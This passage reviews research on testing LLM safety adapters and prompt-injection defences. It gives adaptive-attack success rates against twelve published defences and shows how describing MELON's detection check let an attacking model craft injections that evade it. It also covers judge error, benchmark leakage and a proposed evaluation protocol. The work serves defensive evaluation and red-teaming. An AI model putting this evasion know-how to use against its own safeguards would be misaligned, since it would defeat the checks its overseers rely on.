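Jain, Hartmann and Li measured the combined effect of repetition and learning in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another that acts as an agent. The attacker reads each response and changes its approach, while the defender starts afresh every round. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. A 1% chance repeated 15 times would give a 14% chance of at least one success, so repetition alone could explain much of the rise. Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

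### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The broadest evidence against static testing comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences and adjusted the attack to each. They used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient attacker ran GCG, and only against one defence.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that proposed a prompt, saw the response and a score, and tried again. Its weights changed as it learned which prompts scored well.
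- A search attacker kept a pool of promising prompts and had a language model rewrite them. A second model graded each result from 1 to 10, because a plain pass or fail would have given the search nothing to build on.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the defences target prompt injection, and only RPO and circuit breakers target jailbreaks. The table gives the success rate of the strongest automated attack reported for each defence.

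| Type of defence | Defence | Result of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
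| | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Results vary somewhat with the underlying model, and the detector figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Data Sentinel's figure measures how well the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's, and an undefended model scores about the same.

Two of these defences, including circuit breakers, are LoRAs. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against circuit breakers on every HarmBench request, as the improved embedding attack had, so the adapter again added no protection when the attacker used its full budget.

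The comparison for Meta-SecAlign is much better because Nasr and colleagues ran the same search on Llama-3.3-70B, the model its adapter modifies. They used 80 cases from AgentDojo, which tests models that use tools, with up to 800 queries per case. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of about 2% for AgentDojo's static attacks, while Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with one fixed template.

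| Model | Fixed template | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The adapter adds 30 percentage points of protection against the fixed template but 4 against the search, which is about three cases out of 80. It made successful attacks slower to find, but 37 queries is still very few. GPT-5 Mini shows the same problem without an adapter. It never failed on the fixed template, but the search broke it in three quarters of cases.

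Knowing how a defence works can help the attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If both runs make the same tool call, it flags the material as containing an injection. When the attacking model had no description of MELON, its search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, by finding injections that happened to work only in the first run. When it was given a description, it wrote injections designed to work only in the first run, and the rate rose to 95%.

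People did even better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans because hundreds of them competed and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

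Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence and followed that defence's original benchmark, so readers can't use the figures to rank the defences. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their results show that strong attacks exist, but not how often ordinary users would find them. They checked the successful attacks by hand, though, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain why their results differ so much from the published ones.

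### Judges that exaggerate attacks

Static tests can also make an attack look stronger than it is. One paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the model stopped refusing, but its answers were mostly too vague or incoherent to be useful.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, therefore scores usefulness as well as willingness. A judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing the answer was, each on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

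(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that agrees to help but contains nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. The judge that matched refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rate weaker jailbreaks higher. StrongREJECT's judge and the HarmBench classifier overstated harm by only about 0.01.

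Part of the explanation is that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to answer everything, so any drop in its scores had to come from lost ability rather than refusal. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals tended to make the answers worse.

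A model can be unsafe even if no single jailbreak scores very high on it, because an attacker can choose the best one for each request. No single jailbreak averaged above 0.74 on any of three ordinary chat models, but choosing the best from a fixed list of 37 for each request gave averages of 0.95 to 0.99.

Chao and colleagues also compared judges, using 200 answers to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples. Three experts supplied the correct labels.

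| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Phrase matching overcounts successful attacks, and the first Llama Guard misses most of them. The HarmBench classifier does worse here than in Souly and colleagues' comparison, largely because it flagged many of the harmless examples. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on which answers it grades.

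An error rate affects high and low success rates differently. If a judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true success rate p appears as

observed rate = s·p + f(1 − p)

If phrase matching counts 90% of successful attacks as successes (s = 0.9) and 10% of failed attacks as successes (f = 0.1), a true success rate of 2% appears as 11.6%, and a true rate of 80% appears as 74%. If these were the rates for the defended and original models, the adapter's measured protection would be 62.4 points instead of 78. When both models have the same error rates, the measured protection equals the true protection multiplied by s − f. The error rates would differ if, for example, the adapter taught the model to refuse in unusual words, because phrase matching would count those refusals as successful attacks.

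A judge's false positives can also offset the harmful answers it misses, so the attack success rate it reports can be nearly right even when many individual decisions are wrong. Mu tested six judges on two sets of answers with human labels. In one set, 73 of 330 answers were harmful. The published precision and F1 score imply that JailbreakBench's judge found about 55 of them and wrongly flagged about 30 others. It would have reported a success rate of 26% instead of 22%, with about 48 of its 330 decisions wrong.

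JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores them separately, agreed most closely with the human labels on both sets. StrongREJECT's judge came second. JADES may have had an advantage on the set its developers built, but it also led on the other. Mu ran most of the judges on the same underlying model, so a judge may do better or worse with the model its developers recommend.

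### Public prompts in training data

Anyone can download AdvBench, so its requests may end up in a developer's training data. A model could then refuse those requests because it has seen them, but refuse new ones less reliably. Switching to another benchmark may not fully avoid the problem, because AdvBench supplied 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests and about 10% of StrongREJECT's.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, separate classifiers that screen requests, on public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but just 33.8% of the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points.

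Young suggests that public prompts had leaked into the training data, but the two groups of prompts also differed in other ways. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, which are harder to recognise. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, while only 10 of the new ones were, so a classifier could get many of the public prompts right by allowing ordinary conversation. The gap shows that a public score can be a poor guide to performance on new prompts, but not how much of the difference comes from leaked data. To isolate the effect of leaked data, an evaluator would need new prompts with the same topics, style and mix as the public ones.

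### The case for static tests

Static tests are quick, cheap and repeatable, and adaptive attacks usually aren't. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all of StrongREJECT in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. *MIXAT* reports that a full GCG run takes days for each model. A developer who retrains an adapter every day has time only for static tests, and the fixed prompts make it easy to see whether today's version is worse than yesterday's.

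A static test can be enough to show that a model is unsafe, for example if the model answers plain harmful requests. Resistance to known jailbreaks also prevents some harm, because many real users will only ever copy existing ones.

The most careful recent test of this kind comes from MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared benchmarks for the AI industry. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then inside jailbreaks taken from published work and practitioners' reports. They report results for 11 jailbreaks and keep the attack prompts private so that developers can't train on them and attackers can't copy them.

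Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The rise was far greater for some categories, such as violent crimes, where the rate went from 1.56% (three answers out of 192) to 16.67%. A test using only plain requests would have ranked violent crimes as the safest of the 11 categories. Role-play and template jailbreaks worked best, producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time. Disguising the text with encodings or small changes worked much less often.

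The average also hides large differences between models. The mean rise was about 21 points among the three smaller models, but three larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The larger models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the disguised requests. Maple and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out mistakes by the judge.

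The judge is the benchmark's main weakness. On a set of answers with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, and the measured rate under attack was half that. The labelled set probably contained harder answers and fewer plain refusals than the benchmark. The judge's true error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown, and Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

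A model's resilience gap is the difference between its results with and without jailbreaks. The gap is useful for comparing general-purpose models, but it is the wrong measure of what an adapter adds. Suppose attacks raise the original model's success rate from 40% to 90% and the defended model's from 2% to 80%. The defended model has the larger gap, 78 points compared with 50, although it is safer in both conditions. Under attack, the adapter lowers the success rate by 10 points, from 90% to 80%.

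The benchmark is also limited by design to single prompts, chosen in advance, from attackers who can't see or change the model's internals. An adapter could do well on it and still fail against ablation, prefilling or a prompt search aimed at that adapter.

### A better test for a safety adapter

A useful test compares the original and defended models under the same attacks and gives the attacker a fair chance to adjust to each. It could proceed as follows:

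1. **Choose the access level and the exact models.** Test the files that users will receive, including any merging and rounding. If attackers can unload the adapter or download the original model, say so, because no score for the defended model then limits what they can do.
2. **Run every feasible attack afresh on both models.** Search for new suffixes, try a range of prefilled openings and retune steering strengths. For ablation, estimate the refusal direction again on the defended model, and repeat the measurement after removing it. Try the original model's direction as well, since it sometimes works better.
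3. **Report success at several budgets.** Give both attackers the same number of queries and the same computing time, and show how success grows with each.
4. **Use two judges with different designs.** Have people label a sample of answers from each model, including answers that the judges agree on, and estimate the error rates separately for the two models.
5. **Check that the harmful answers are useful.** An attacked model that produces nonsense is less dangerous than its success rate suggests. Measure its general ability after the attack, and compare the original and defended models' abilities without one.
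6. **Measure needless refusals.** JailbreakBench's harmless requests match its harmful ones by topic, which makes them suitable. Placing some of them inside the same jailbreaks would show whether the adapter recognises harm or merely refuses anything that looks like an attack.

The third step needs several budgets. For example, suppose each independent attempt succeeds 20% of the time on the original model and 2% on the defended one.

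| Attempts | Original model | Defended model | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 71 points |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 13 points |

The same adapter looks modest, excellent or weak depending on how many attempts the evaluator makes before stopping. If the evaluator plots attack success against the number of attempts, a provider that blocks users after ten suspicious requests can use a different point on the curve from someone releasing open weights, where attackers face no such limit.

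An evaluator with a limited budget can run the static tests on every version and save the adaptive ones for versions that pass. Attacking 100 distinct requests thoroughly is better than sending 520 once each. Nasr and colleagues also recommend that researchers try to break their own defences by hand, since a defence's inventors are often best placed to find its weak points.
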